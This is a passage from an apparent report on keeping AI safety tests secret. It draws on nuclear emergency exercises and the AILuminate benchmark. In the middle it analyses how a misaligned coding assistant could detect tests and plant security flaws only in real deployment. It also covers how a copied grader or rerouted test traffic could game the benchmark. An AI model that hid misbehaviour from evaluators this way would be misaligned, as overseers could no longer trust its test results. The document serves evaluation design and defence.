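No safety regulator could release half the models that look dangerous, but it could reject all of them and approve half of those that look safe. Faking again gains 0.5, accuracy is again 75%, and no unsafe model gets through, although half the safe ones stay blocked. If faking cost 0.9, the regulator could approve 90% of the safe-looking models without tempting anyone to fake. Held-out items help because they raise that cost.

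Another weakness of the lottery is that the evaluator has to commit to it in advance. Once nobody fakes, the evaluator can see which applicants are qualified and would do better to approve exactly those. Applicants who expect the evaluator to do so will start faking again. Braverman and Garg prove that every lottery more accurate than the best fixed rule has this problem, at least when applicants differ along a single scale. They do not consider secrecy a practical alternative, because some information about the rule will inevitably leak over time.

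### The case for publishing

If developers respond to a test by making their models safer, there is much less reason to keep the test secret. For example, a developer that learns that a test covers advice on poisoning may train its model to stop giving such advice, which reduces a real risk whatever the developer's motive. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues note that the case for transparency depends on whether developers are gaming the test or improving their models. They propose keeping a test's content private while publishing its design.

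Publishing also tells developers about hazards they have missed. In the 20-category example, a developer that has thought of only 12 categories can repair at most 12, however high the penalty. Government specialists may know of biological or nuclear hazards that a software company would overlook. The evaluator can publish all 20 categories and hide only which five it will test, which informs the developer and keeps the random draw as a deterrent.

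Institutions outside AI have gamed published criteria. Ederer and colleagues cite American law schools that cut full-time places to raise their students' median test scores, and hospitals that avoided sick patients after public report cards were introduced. In both cases, the institution could raise its published figure without teaching or treating anyone better. These examples don't establish that hidden rules would have produced better schools or hospitals.

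A published refusal test has a similar weakness if a model can pass by refusing every request. Publishing a test is safer when the easiest way to raise the score is to fix the problem being tested. Even then, developers may train on the test task, which means giving the model practice on the same type of question without showing it the actual items.

### A simulated market for AI models

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when an evaluator moves from public to private benchmarks. Six companies offer models with different levels of six skills: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. An evaluator scores the models on 13 benchmarks, nine of which are added during the run. Customers in 51 groups choose between the models, four types of funder invest in the companies, a regulator responds to incidents, and a media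 actor reports on events. Each run lasts 40 rounds, each representing a month.

The researchers compared five arrangements. The benchmarks were all public in the first, all private in the second and mostly private in the third. The fourth mixed eight public, three partly private and two private benchmarks. The fifth was a control in which reporting was private but models were scored exactly as they were on the public benchmarks. The researchers ran the simulation for each arrangement 10 times with language models making the decisions for companies, funders and the regulator, and 50 times with simple rules instead.

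The study measured the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs it best matched. In the language-model runs, moving from all-public to all-private benchmarks narrowed this gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. It widened the gap on the other three (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning) in all 10 runs. The rule-based runs matched these results on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.

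The clinical benchmark shows how the gap can widen. It mainly measures medical knowledge, but the benchmarks as a whole reward reasoning more, so companies invest more in reasoning. The private version of the clinical benchmark gives knowledge less weight and reasoning more. Suppose a model scores 80 on reasoning and 60 on knowledge. If knowledge counts for 65% of the benchmark and reasoning for 35%, the model scores 67 overall. If each counts for half, its score rises to 70, even though it is no better at medicine and its clinical customers are no happier.

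The gaps widened because the private benchmarks weighted the skills differently from the public ones, not because they were secret. Dave and colleagues used the different weights to stand in for contamination and other differences between public and private tests. In the control, where the weights stayed the same, each gap widened in only 40–70% of runs, with no stable pattern. A held-out set comparable to the practice set corresponds to this control.

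The simulation also provides little evidence about incentives. In the rule-based runs, 93–96% of the change came from applying different weights to the same skills. Changes in what companies worked on had no detectable effect on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. None of the simulated companies were instructed to target the hidden weights, though a determined real company might do so.

Dave and colleagues call the result a hypothesis because it depends on assumptions they wrote into the simulation, including the benchmark weights and what customers want. When they included a test of specialist knowledge in the initial benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps no longer widened in the rule-based runs. When they counted only the customers who care most about safety, four of the 13 results changed direction. They have not checked whether any real private benchmark shifts credit in this way, and they leave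 out the internal tests that companies use to decide on releases. They also have no real case to compare the simulation with, because no market has changed only its policy on private benchmarks.

### When the model itself plays the game

Unlike a developer, a strategic model can game a test without knowing which hazards or items it contains, as long as it can tell that it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues analyse this using the example of a company that runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests before using it for 10,000 real tasks. The company deploys the assistant only if it finds no deliberately planted security flaws in the tests. A misaligned assistant's goal is to plant as many flaws as possible in real use, and in the simplest version of the example it gains nothing from writing secure code.

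If the assistant always recognises tests, behaving well on them is no evidence of good intentions. Its results still show a minimum level of ability, because it cannot fake a skill it lacks.

If it can never tell, it has to plant flaws at the same rate p in tests and in real use. It does best by choosing the p that maximises its chance of passing multiplied by the number of flaws it can then plant:

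(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

The assistant's best rate is 1 in 1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws. With 2,000 tests it would halve its rate, so the chance of catching it would stay at about 63%, but the expected number of flaws after a pass would fall to five. By the same formula, if secure work is worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as a planted flaw, it does best never to plant any, because the risk of losing deployment is too great.

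In the intermediate case, a few real tasks contain a sign that no test can reproduce, such as a payment that actually goes through, and nothing marks the tests as tests. The assistant can plant a flaw only when it sees the sign and write secure code otherwise. If the sign appears in 1% of real tasks, the assistant plants about 100 flaws with no risk of failing a test. In this simple version, waiting for the sign is the best strategy if the sign appears in more than about one in 1,000 real tasks. Running more tests doesn't help, because the assistant behaves well in all of them.

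If tests often contain signs that they are tests, while real tasks rarely contain signs that they are real, a task with no sign is probably real. The assistant's best opportunity to plant flaws is then when it sees no sign, and the company can catch it with any test that also lacks one, so more tests help in this case. Removing clues from the tests is therefore not enough, because a strategic model can also rely on clues that appear only in real use.

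All of this assumes that the company can recognise a flaw. If the grader cannot distinguish some harm from good work, the assistant has no reason to avoid that harm, even when it cannot identify tests. Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from the 1,000-test calculation that enough testing can reduce the harm to almost nothing. That conclusion fails if the grader misses some kinds of harm, or if the assistant can sometimes be sure it is in real use.

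## The record of nuclear emergency exercises: predictable scenarios, secrecy and backups

The simulated developer in Truong and colleagues' repeated game learned which topics the evaluator tended to choose. Emergency crews at American nuclear power plants could also learn what to expect from their tests. Every two years they took part in a graded exercise that simulated an accident, and by the 2000s almost all of these accidents ended with radioactive material escaping from the plant. Regulators came to believe that crews were acting on the ending they expected instead of the information they had at the time, a problem the regulators call *pre-conditioning*.

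Even if each script was new and secret, the players still knew roughly how the exercise would end.

### How a graded exercise works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's nuclear plants. It requires each plant to hold a graded exercise every two years with the state and local agencies that would respond to a real accident. NRC inspectors assess the plant's staff, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) assesses the outside agencies.

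*Players* respond as though the accident were real. *Controllers* run the simulation and give players instrument readings and messages on a timetable, while *evaluators* watch and take notes. These are large events. More than 400 people took part in a two-day exercise at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in May 2012, according to DeWitte's *Nuclear emergency planning overhaul draws fire* (2012). They included staff from two hospitals, several ambulance operators, and reception sites for evacuees in two other cities.

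The company that runs the plant writes the scenario, in coordination with state and local agencies. It must submit the scenario at least 60 days before the exercise, according to an earlier edition of the inspectors' instructions, the NRC's *Attachment 71114.08*. The current edition, the scenario-review part of the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), calls for a meeting about 45 days before the exercise, at which the company's scenario staff go through the scenario with NRC inspectors and FEMA. The NRC keeps the scenario out of its public files until the exercise is over.

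A nuclear company therefore writes its own test, much as a Chinese chatbot company does. Its employees write the scenario, so it is secret only from the colleagues who will be tested on it.

The main part of the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026) is a separate procedure for the exercise itself. Inspectors concentrate on how the players classify the emergency, notify the authorities, estimate radiation doses and recommend protective actions such as evacuation. The four classes of emergency, in rising order of severity, are unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. The plant should tell state and local authorities the class within 15 minutes of declaring it. Inspectors judge each classification and notification against the information the players had at the time.

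The plant's staff then hold a formal critique and present their conclusions to senior management. Until they finish, the NRC's inspectors may not reveal which weaknesses they saw. If the staff missed or played down a weakness that the inspectors noticed, that failure can become a finding against the plant. The inspectors' notes therefore work like a held-out answer key. Because the staff don't know what the inspectors noticed, they can't safely limit their critique to those points.

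### How the scenarios became predictable

The NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011), the rule that tried to fix predictable exercise scenarios, explains how they arose. Companies had run many graded exercises and understood what the NRC and FEMA wanted to see, so they designed each scenario to use every important emergency function in a way that was easy to evaluate. A large release gives everyone something to do, including the dose assessors and evacuation planners, who would have nothing to demonstrate if the control room fixed the accident in the first hour.

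The NRC lists four features that appeared in almost all of these scenarios. Each gave players a shortcut:

| Regular feature of the scenario | What an experienced player could assume |
|---|---|
| Players cannot bring the accident under control before a release | Early repairs will fail, whatever the crew does |
| The release comes after the plant declares a general emergency | Nothing will escape during the three lower classes |
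| The emergency moves through the classes in order | There will be time to prepare for each stage |
| The release stops before the exercise ends | Nobody will have to manage a release that goes on for days |

These accidents were also unrealistic. The NRC considered their timing improbable and thought a reactor's containment was unlikely to fail on and off as the scripts required. In the Iowa exercise, a truck with mechanical problems ran into the plant and set off equipment failures that eventually led to a release. An NRC spokeswoman told DeWitte that such endings had become "rote" and that everybody knew what was coming.

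Under these conditions, a player can look competent without diagnosing anything. Suppose an official orders an evacuation at ten in the morning, before the readings justify it. A scripted release of radioactive material follows by early afternoon, and the order looks prudent. An evaluator who judges by the outcome cannot tell good judgement from a good guess about the script, so it is important that the NRC judges decisions by the information available at the time.

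The evidence that players did this comes from the regulator's observations. The 2011 rule says only that predictable scenarios "may precondition" responders, but the NRC (2012) was firmer in a public statement the following May. It described plant staff and state and local officials as so used to evacuation scenarios that they made decisions long before the available information supported them. It added that in a real emergency, this could expose people to road accidents during an unnecessary evacuation. The statement, which the NRC wrote to rebut a critical press article, doesn't count the premature decisions or name any plants. It is good evidence that experienced regulators saw a problem, but it can't show how common the problem was.

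The opposite error also occurred in real incidents. Between 2000 and 2009, the NRC found 13 cases in which a plant declared an emergency too late or not at all. The two findings are compatible because declaring an emergency is a separate decision that comes before ordering an evacuation. Players in an exercise know that an emergency is coming, whereas a real one may begin with an ambiguous reading on an ordinary shift. Exercises that always escalate therefore give little practice in deciding whether there is an emergency.

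### The attempt to make exercises less predictable

In June 2006, the NRC's commissioners told their staff to develop scenarios that would "help avoid anticipatory responses associated with preconditioning of participants". The scenarios were to range from little or no radioactive release to a large one, and to include attacks on plants, a concern since 11 September 2001.

Two years later, a joint task force took detailed proposals to 20 focus groups with 612 participants. Almost two-thirds came from state and local government and 16% from industry. FEMA/NRC's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness Exercise Scenario Task Force* (2008) summarises their comments, which contain most of the arguments for and against varied scenarios.

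Supporters pointed out that an accident that stops short of a general emergency is realistic and makes players respond to events instead of working through a checklist. It might also reassure the public that not every incident at a nuclear plant leads to the worst outcome.

The main objection was that players would lose practice. If no radioactive material escapes in the scenario, they may never get to order an evacuation, estimate a dose or issue public instructions. Local agencies have high staff turnover, so someone who misses one full exercise may leave before the next. People whose jobs begin only at a general emergency might stop coming. Evaluators could test the missing skills in separate drills or interviews, but these would lack the pressure and confusion of a full exercise.

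Other participants worried that the task force's remedy would also be predictable. Exercises already ran in a six-year cycle, which has room for three graded ones. The task force wanted one with no release, one with a release reaching two to five miles from the plant, and one with a release reaching five to ten miles. Anyone who had seen two of these would know the third. Players would also recognise an attack scenario in advance, because an unusual number of police would be taking part.

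The task force reported that it had changed the scenario requirements considerably in response to the comments. For attack scenarios, it shifted the evaluation from police tactics towards coordination between the plant and outside agencies. The NRC rejected a purely voluntary scheme because the agency could not have made voluntary changes permanent or consistent across all plants.

The final rule appeared in November 2011. Appendix E to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations requires companies to use scenarios that give reasonable assurance that participants will not act on what they have been conditioned to expect. Over an eight-year cycle, the exercises must include an attack on the plant, an accident with little or no radioactive release, and an emergency that begins at, or quickly escalates to, one of the two highest emergency classes.

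An eight-year cycle has four graded exercises. If exactly one has no release, a crew that recommends evacuation every time will now be wrong once per cycle. A crew that keeps count can do better, because the chance that the next exercise has no release rises from one in four at the start of the cycle to one in three after one exercise with a release, one in two after two, and certainty after three. If the no-release exercise comes early, the crew can again expect a release in every remaining exercise of the cycle.

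The company could instead give each exercise an independent one-in-four chance of having no release. Players could then not use the count of past exercises to predict the next one, but in about 32% of cycles every exercise would have a release. A compromise is to guarantee one no-release exercise per cycle and occasionally add a second at random. After seeing one, players could not be sure it was the last, although a crew that reached its fourth exercise without one would still know that the fourth would have no release.

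Regulators still have good reason to fix the requirements in public, because companies need to know what the law demands of them. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2009), Chairman Dale Klein asked staff to define the planning cycle in the regulations and to clearly describe the minimum functions that each exercise and each cycle must cover. But every fixed minimum also gives players a little information about the next scenario.

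A larger gap in the rule is that only the company must do the no-release exercise. State and local agencies may instead practice a traditional scenario with a general emergency. These agencies decide whether to evacuate, so the officials most likely to order an unnecessary evacuation can avoid the scenario designed to correct that habit.

The Union of Concerned Scientists and Greenpeace attacked the new rules, and some press accounts described them as weakening safety requirements. Local emergency officials in Iowa disagreed, and one told DeWitte he welcomed the wider choice of scenarios. Another said responders to the severe floods of 2008 had felt better prepared because of their nuclear exercises. This suggests that even predictable exercises teach people to work together.

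In its 2012 statement, the NRC asserted that the new rule fixed the problem of premature evacuation decisions. But the rule had been in force for less than five months, and each plant had only one graded exercise every two years, so there had been little time to find out whether anyone behaved differently.

The requirements may soon change again, because on 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad rewrite of its reactor regulations, including those on emergency preparedness. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the commission hopes to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

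### Keeping the script secret, and what happens when it leaks

Scenarios have to stay secret as well as vary. Inspectors check that a new scenario is reasonably different from the exercises and drills of the previous two years. The plant may reuse some of the conditions that trigger an emergency declaration, but if it repeats a whole scenario, inspectors should ask how it has controlled the information. After the exercise, the NRC may check the script for sensitive material and publish it.

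During the exercise, information can leak in smaller ways. Controllers may give players only information they have "earned", for example by taking a reading or sending someone to look. A controller who prompts a player towards the right answer may hide a weakness, and inspectors can treat the prompt as a failure by the plant. The NRC also warns its own inspectors not to leave scenario papers lying around or hover where an important decision is about to be made, because a group gathered beside one desk would show players where to expect trouble.

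The NRC may ask for a remedial exercise if staff knew so much of the scenario in advance that the plant can no longer use the exercise to assess their key skills and find out what needs correcting. The procedure gives the example of a plant that reuses, in the graded exercise, much of a scenario that the same people recently practised. Inspectors decide case by case, based on how much leaked, how many people saw it and what positions they hold. A leak of the timeline to a shift manager would presumably matter more than a security guard's glimpse of the exercise's weather forecast.

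The NRC's scenario-review procedure has no rule on reserve scenarios, so a plant does not have to prepare a second one and have it reviewed in case the first leaks. The remedy for a leak is to repeat the exercise, which requires a new scenario. Scenarios are usually submitted 60 days before an exercise and jointly reviewed 45 days before, which suggests a delay of at least two months unless the NRC allows a shorter timetable.

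A reserve scenario would remove most of that delay. The company could submit two scenarios together, and the NRC and FEMA could review both before anyone knew whether the second would be needed. This would roughly double the work of writing and review, but the NRC budgets only 10 to 12 hours for reviewing a scenario, compared with 80 to 85 for inspecting the exercise. Reassembling hundreds of players would still be expensive. Different people would also need to hold each scenario, since a careless employee with access to both could leak both.

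A leak visibly affected the result of a security test at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee in June 2003, when guards defended the plant against four mock attacks. Two of the guards had seen computer simulations of the attacks beforehand. The simulations had predicted that the defenders would lose at least two of the four, but they won them all. In January 2004, the US Energy Department's Inspector General reported that the results were tainted and unreliable. Comparing a result with an independent forecast serves a similar purpose to measuring a score gap and works even with only one set of scenarios, but someone has to make a credible forecast before the test.

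### Surprise, and what it would cost

Players know the date of an exercise even when its script is perfectly secret. In *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness (or Pretending)*, Lochbaum (2016) criticises this predictability. Companies schedule exercises months ahead, so the best-qualified people are rarely on holiday. The exercises take place during working hours on weekdays and almost always end in time for everyone to go home. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima came without months of warning, and each continued past the end of a shift.

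An unannounced drill would test what a scheduled one can't, such as how quickly people answer the phone at three in the morning and whether the deputies know what to do. It would also prevent last-minute rehearsal. Lochbaum describes an incident at the Millstone plant in Connecticut in which rehearsal did not prevent mistakes. Two days before a reactor test, the operators practised it several times in a simulator, each with a colleague assigned to check every step. Some of the people who had rehearsed were absent on the day of the test. An operator turned a switch the wrong way, and neither the checker nor a supervisor noticed. The operator then made the same mistake three more times, and reactor power, which should have stayed constant, rose by 8%.

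The rehearsals had gone smoothly, so the checkers had never had to catch an error. A deliberate mistake in the simulator would have tested them. Such a mistake is in effect a trap item for the checker, and it can be used even when the date is known in advance.

A fully unannounced exercise would be hard to arrange at the scale of the Iowa one. If all 400 participants attended on both days, the exercise took up 800 working days. Planners can fit a scheduled exercise around the normal work of hospitals, ambulance crews and police. A surprise exercise would either call people away from patients and emergencies or have to excuse those who were busy, and then it would no longer measure the full response. Evaluators also have to be in position before an exercise starts, and their arrival gives some warning.

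Lochbaum proposes only partial surprise. Organisers could sometimes remove one or two key people so that their deputies have to step in. They could simulate a night-time accident by holding players at the door and admitting them at staggered intervals, as if they had been called from home. They could also force a change of shift three or four hours into the exercise. These measures would provide much of the benefit of surprise while keeping the date fixed. They would not test whether the telephone list works at night, but the plant could check that with a small unannounced drill involving only the people on the list.

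### What carries over to AI tests

Players in nuclear exercises learned how the scenarios usually unfolded, even though there was no fixed answer key to memorise. A developer or a model can likewise learn the usual form of a safety test, and new items that unfold the same way do little to prevent this. The evaluator has to vary how situations develop and end, as well as their details.

A nuclear exercise in which no radiation is released can expose a crew that always calls for an evacuation. An AI test likewise needs questions that the model should answer, to expose a model that refuses everything. The Chinese standard handles this better than the nuclear rule, because it tests as many questions that a model should answer as questions it should refuse, whereas a plant may face only one no-release exercise in eight years.

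Quotas are a problem in AI tests too. If an evaluator announces that a tenth of the items will be harmless lookalikes, a developer can tune its model to refuse about nine-tenths of whatever resembles the test. The evaluator can instead publish a minimum for each kind of item and keep the actual proportions secret. It should also check for clues like the extra police officers. A test that gives a model unusual tools, or far more detailed instructions than real users write, may reveal the kind of scenario before the model makes its first decision.

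An AI evaluator could easily copy the NRC's order of marking. It would test a model, withhold the results, and ask the developer to list the model's weaknesses. Comparing that list with the evaluator's findings would show how well the developer understands its model and how candid it is. A developer that already knew the findings could list only those weaknesses. The comparison would be fair only if the developer had enough access and time to examine the model thoroughly itself.

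Other nuclear practices depend on the players being human. A plant stages few exercises because each one is expensive. If it passes all four exercises in a cycle, and they are treated as independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. By the same calculation, a model that passes 1,000 independent tests has a failure rate below 0.3%, provided it behaves the same way in real use.

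An unannounced exercise at a nuclear plant hides the date so that staff can't clear their schedules or send deputies. Neither is possible for a model, so an evaluator can test it at any hour without warning or extra expense. Only the content of the test can give it away, so an unannounced test of a model has to hide the fact that it is a test.

Evaluators can also give fresh copies of the same model an identical opening, then have the accident worsen for half the copies and subside for the rest. No copy remembers the other version. If a copy orders an evacuation before the two versions diverge, and the readings so far do not justify it, it is acting on an expectation of how the scenario will unfold. A human crew would remember the first run, so evaluators would have to compare different crews and allow for differences in their skill.

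Leaks are much worse for AI tests, however, because models are copied. When a nuclear exercise script leaks, inspectors can count the players who saw it, and the company can replace them. If a test script enters a model's training data, every copy of the model may have learned from it, so the evaluator can't solve the problem by testing another copy and needs other test items. A reserve therefore matters more for AI tests than for nuclear exercises.

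Waiting does not make a published AI test script safe to reuse either. The NRC's two-year comparison makes sense for people, who forget details and change jobs, so a company can eventually bring back an old scenario. But a script on the public web can enter the training data of every later model. Publishing a nuclear script after the exercise lets outsiders judge whether the test was demanding and does little harm to the next exercise. An AI evaluator that does the same has to retire that script permanently, and each further script it publishes gives later models another example of how its tests unfold.

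## How secret AI safety tests are built, guarded and replaced

An evaluator that has to retire a leaked test needs a replacement ready, which means writing far more items than one test requires. MLCommons, a non-profit association of technology companies and academics, did this for AILuminate, its benchmark of hazardous prompts. AILuminate tests a chatbot with single questions, such as how to make a bomb, and counts the hazardous answers.

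### Commissioning the prompts

MLCommons bought its prompts from outside suppliers, according to *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). It listed more than 25 candidates, invited six to submit full proposals and hired three. Each supplier wrote about a third of the prompts, spread evenly over 12 hazard categories and two kinds of user. One kind asks for hazardous material outright, while the other knows a little about AI safety measures and offers a pretext, such as being a safety researcher.

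The suppliers had to write new prompts, which MLCommons owns and the suppliers may not license to other customers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) add in *Double Blind Evals* that suppliers worked under strict non-disclosure terms and that MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even within the working groups that designed the benchmark. Those groups include employees of companies whose models AILuminate grades.

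A prompt can leak before the test exists if a supplier drafts it with a commercial chatbot, because the chatbot's developer may keep a copy. MLCommons required suppliers to record whether a language model had written or translated any part of each prompt, which at least makes it possible to check later whether that model has an advantage. According to a checklist of precautions Ghosh and colleagues published with the benchmark, MLCommons had not searched the web for copies of its prompts.

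### One pool, four tests

According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as one AILuminate test needed. MLCommons then randomly drew two sets of 12,000 prompts from this pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. One is a practice set that developers can get, and the other is the official held-out set, which stays secret. There is also a reserve, but Ghosh and colleagues do not give its size. Because the practice and official sets come from the same pool, a score gap between them is unlikely to come from a difference in difficulty.

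MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists four tests built from these sets:

| Test | Prompts | Grader | May the developer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, openly licensed | Open-source model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open-source model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' secret grader | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | MLCommons' secret grader | Yes |

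The documents give different sources for the demo prompts. *Technical Users* describes them as a random sample of the official test, which would mean that MLCommons had published a tenth of its secret prompts. That description is probably a mistake, because Ghosh and colleagues and MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* both describe them as a sample of the practice set. Outsiders can't check this by comparing the demo prompts with the official ones, because the official ones are secret.

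After an official test, the developer receives a report with an overall grade and a grade for each of the 12 hazards, and no log of individual prompts. Coarse grades reveal less than exact scores, so the test stays useful for longer, but 13 grades reveal more than a single pass or fail. MLCommons does not run the official test on demand, though according to the checklist it had not adopted a strict limit on the number of evaluations per developer.

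The practice tests reveal much more, since developers can see how the grader classified each response. One run of the online practice test could give a developer up to 12,000 verdicts from the secret grader. The developer could then train an imitation of the grader on them.

### Why the grader is secret too

AILuminate's grader is a group of language models that vote on whether each response breaks the benchmark's guidelines. MLCommons keeps the choice of models, their training data and the voting rule confidential. A developer with a copy of the grader could build it into a chatbot and have the chatbot refuse whenever the grader flagged a draft answer. The chatbot would then get a perfect score while still giving any harmful answers the grader missed.

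The score is the percentage of responses that the grader marks as violating the guidelines. MLCommons divides this by a reference score, which is the higher of the scores of the two safest models with fairly open licences and fewer than 15 billion parameters. If the reference score is 2%, a model that scores 0.9% has a ratio of 0.45 and earns "Very Good". A model at 2.4% earns "Good", and one at 7% earns "Poor".

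Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute threshold of 0.1%. That allows 12 violations on the whole official test and one in any hazard category. With one violation in 1,000 prompts, a model's true rate could still be almost 0.5% at the 95% confidence level, so an "Excellent" in a single category is weaker evidence than the 0.1% threshold suggests. Ghosh and colleagues consider mistakes by the grader the largest source of error. They tuned the grader to avoid missing violations, so it also flags many acceptable answers. The same grader scores the reference models, so much of this bias cancels out in the ratio.

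A chatbot that refused every question would also get the top grade. MLCommons acknowledges this but says such a system would be an outlier. The Chinese standard handles this better by capping refusals.

### Rules for developers

AILuminate's rules forbid some kinds of gaming that the test cannot detect. Developers may not study the topics in the hazard categories and tune a model to refuse questions about them selectively. If a company advertises a result, it must offer the same model with the same system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation) and the same safety features that MLCommons tested. Anyone who quotes a result must give the benchmark version and label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete.

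MLCommons checks compliance through technical measures and periodic declarations from developers. It can withdraw the right to use its trademark, publicly correct false claims, or ban a system permanently, even for an accidental breach. These penalties could matter to a company that wants a published grade, but they do little to deter one that uses the test only internally.

Developers may use the practice set to check their safety work repeatedly, but they should not train on it. MLCommons warns that training on it would make it useless for predicting the official grade. The licence on the public sample forbids training, but according to the checklist, MLCommons had no signed agreements with developers to that effect, had put no canary strings in the sample, and did not regularly search the web for leaked test prompts.

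### Retiring prompts and opening the reserve

Even if a secret prompt never leaks, it stops being useful for comparing new models once they all refuse it. MLCommons (2026) plans to replace prompts when measurements show that they no longer distinguish safer models from less safe ones, that nearly all models pass them, or that they duplicate other prompts. If retiring prompts leaves too few in a hazard category, MLCommons plans to add that gap to the specification for the next batch. It is building the first parts of this system during 2026, so it does not yet have a record of regular rotation to judge.

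This policy works better for comparing models than for checking their safety. Suppose every current model refuses a plain request for a nerve agent recipe, and the evaluator retires the prompt. If a training mistake makes next year's model answer such requests again, the test may miss it. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping some easy prompts permanently and reporting the results separately, as a minimum that every model must meet.

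An evaluator can use the reserve both to replace leaked prompts and to detect leaks. Ghosh and colleagues suggest rotating reserve prompts through the official set and monitoring for overfitting. For example, an evaluator might mix 500 unused prompts into 11,500 old ones. If a model gives violating answers to 2% of the old prompts and 5% of the new ones, the gap is about three times its standard error. If other models find both groups equally hard, the old prompts have probably leaked to that model's developer, and the evaluator should replace them all.

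MLCommons also wants more people to write prompts. Besides hired specialists, it plans to admit its own staff, volunteers from member organisations and authenticated members of the public, all of whom must qualify first. This should make the prompts more varied, so models will find it harder to learn their format. But more people will know some of the secret prompts, and some volunteers may work for companies whose models AILuminate tests. MLCommons will record who wrote each prompt, so it could exclude prompts by a developer's employees when it grades that developer's model.

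MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a scheme for rating benchmarks, as evidence of AILuminate's durability. AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity, while the median of 26 benchmarks was 5. But MLCommons designs its prompt measurements around the failures that BenchRisk lists, so the rating partly reflects how closely MLCommons followed the list.

### Keeping scores comparable after a rotation

Rotating test questions makes scores from different years hard to compare. Kolen (2025) gives the example of a 40-item school test whose average score rises from 27 to 30 between two years with different questions. The pupils may have improved, the new questions may be easier, or both may be true.

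Exam boards solve this by repeating some questions, called *anchor items*. Both groups answer the anchors, so any difference on those items reflects the groups and not the rest of the test (*A Comparison of Four Linear Equating Methods for the Common-Item Nonequivalent Groups*, 2013).

Suppose an evaluator replaces 800 prompts in a set of 1,000 and keeps 200 as anchors:

| | Whole set | Anchors |
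|---|---|---|
| Last year's model, old set | 94% safe | 95% safe |
| This year's model, new set | 92% safe | 97% safe |

This year's model does 2 points better on the anchors, so it would probably have scored about 96% on the old set, even though its raw score is lower than last year's. The new set is therefore about 4 points harder. This estimate is rough, because with 200 anchors the standard error of the 2-point difference is also about 2 points. With 2,000 anchors it would fall to about 0.6.

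MLCommons plans to use *item response theory*, which exam boards use to estimate the difficulty of each question. In a common version, the chance of a safe answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ describes how safe the model is, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. If a is 1, a model with θ = 3 answers safely 95% of the time when the difficulty is 0, and 73% of the time when it is 2.

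The zero point and unit of this scale are arbitrary, so an evaluator who re-estimates the difficulties next year may get different numbers for the same prompts. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) uses the anchors to find two constants, A and B, that convert each new difficulty b into Ab + B on the old scale. Suppose three anchors had difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 last year, and this year's estimates are −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Then A is 1 and B is 0.5, so a new prompt with a difficulty of 1 this year has a difficulty of 1.5 on last year's scale. The method gives more weight to anchors with more responses and drops those whose estimates are unstable.

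Without planned anchors, scores from different versions of a test can become impossible to compare. This happened with the Hugging Face leaderboard, which ranked openly available models. According to *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), scores on its first and second versions measured different things and could not be compared. The versions overlapped only partly, in a collection of tasks called BIG-Bench, which could have served as an anchor.

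Anchors also have to suit the models being tested. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) estimates difficulty from a panel of reference models and generates new prompts when a model falls outside the panel's range. A model safer than the whole panel may pass every anchor, in which case they can't show how much safer it is.

Leaked anchors are worse, because they bias the result in the developer's favour. If this year's model did well on the anchors only because its developer had trained on them, the evaluator would conclude that the new prompts were hard and raise the model's score. Anchors also stay in use longer than other prompts. An evaluator should replace them gradually and look for anchors that have suddenly become easier for one developer's models.

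Item response theory also needs a lot of data. Exam boards can draw on thousands of candidates, while an AI evaluator may have only a few dozen models, many of them closely related. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on when such methods support claims about AI models and when they distort them.

AI evaluators have a simpler option than exam boards because they can run last year's unchanged model on this year's prompts. If it scored 94% on the old set and scores 90% on the new one, the new set is about 4 points harder for that model. AILuminate's ratio to a reference model works similarly, as long as the reference stays the same. If a new set doubles every model's violation rate, the ratios do not change. But the method fails if the new prompts are harder for some models than for others, and it does not help with the fixed 0.1% threshold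 for "Excellent".

### How a query gives away the prompt

An evaluator can download an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers (its *weights*) are public, and test it on a private computer. But most leading commercial models run only on servers that the developer controls or rents, and the evaluator reaches them through an *API*, a connection for sending text and receiving answers. Encryption protects a prompt in transit, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it, and the developer can then read it.

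One official run of AILuminate on such a model therefore exposes all 12,000 secret prompts to the developer. The developer may log them to investigate misuse or fix faults, and someone may later add the logs to training data without knowing what they contain.

Thousands of requests for weapons and abuse material would also trigger the provider's misuse alarms, so MLCommons makes agreements with providers to let its test traffic through. But this means the provider can identify the test traffic, and a dishonest provider could route it to a more cautious version of the model. An evaluator could guard against this by also sending a small sample of prompts from ordinary accounts and comparing the answers, though the provider might soon close those accounts for triggering its misuse alarms.

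### Two capability tests with secret tiers

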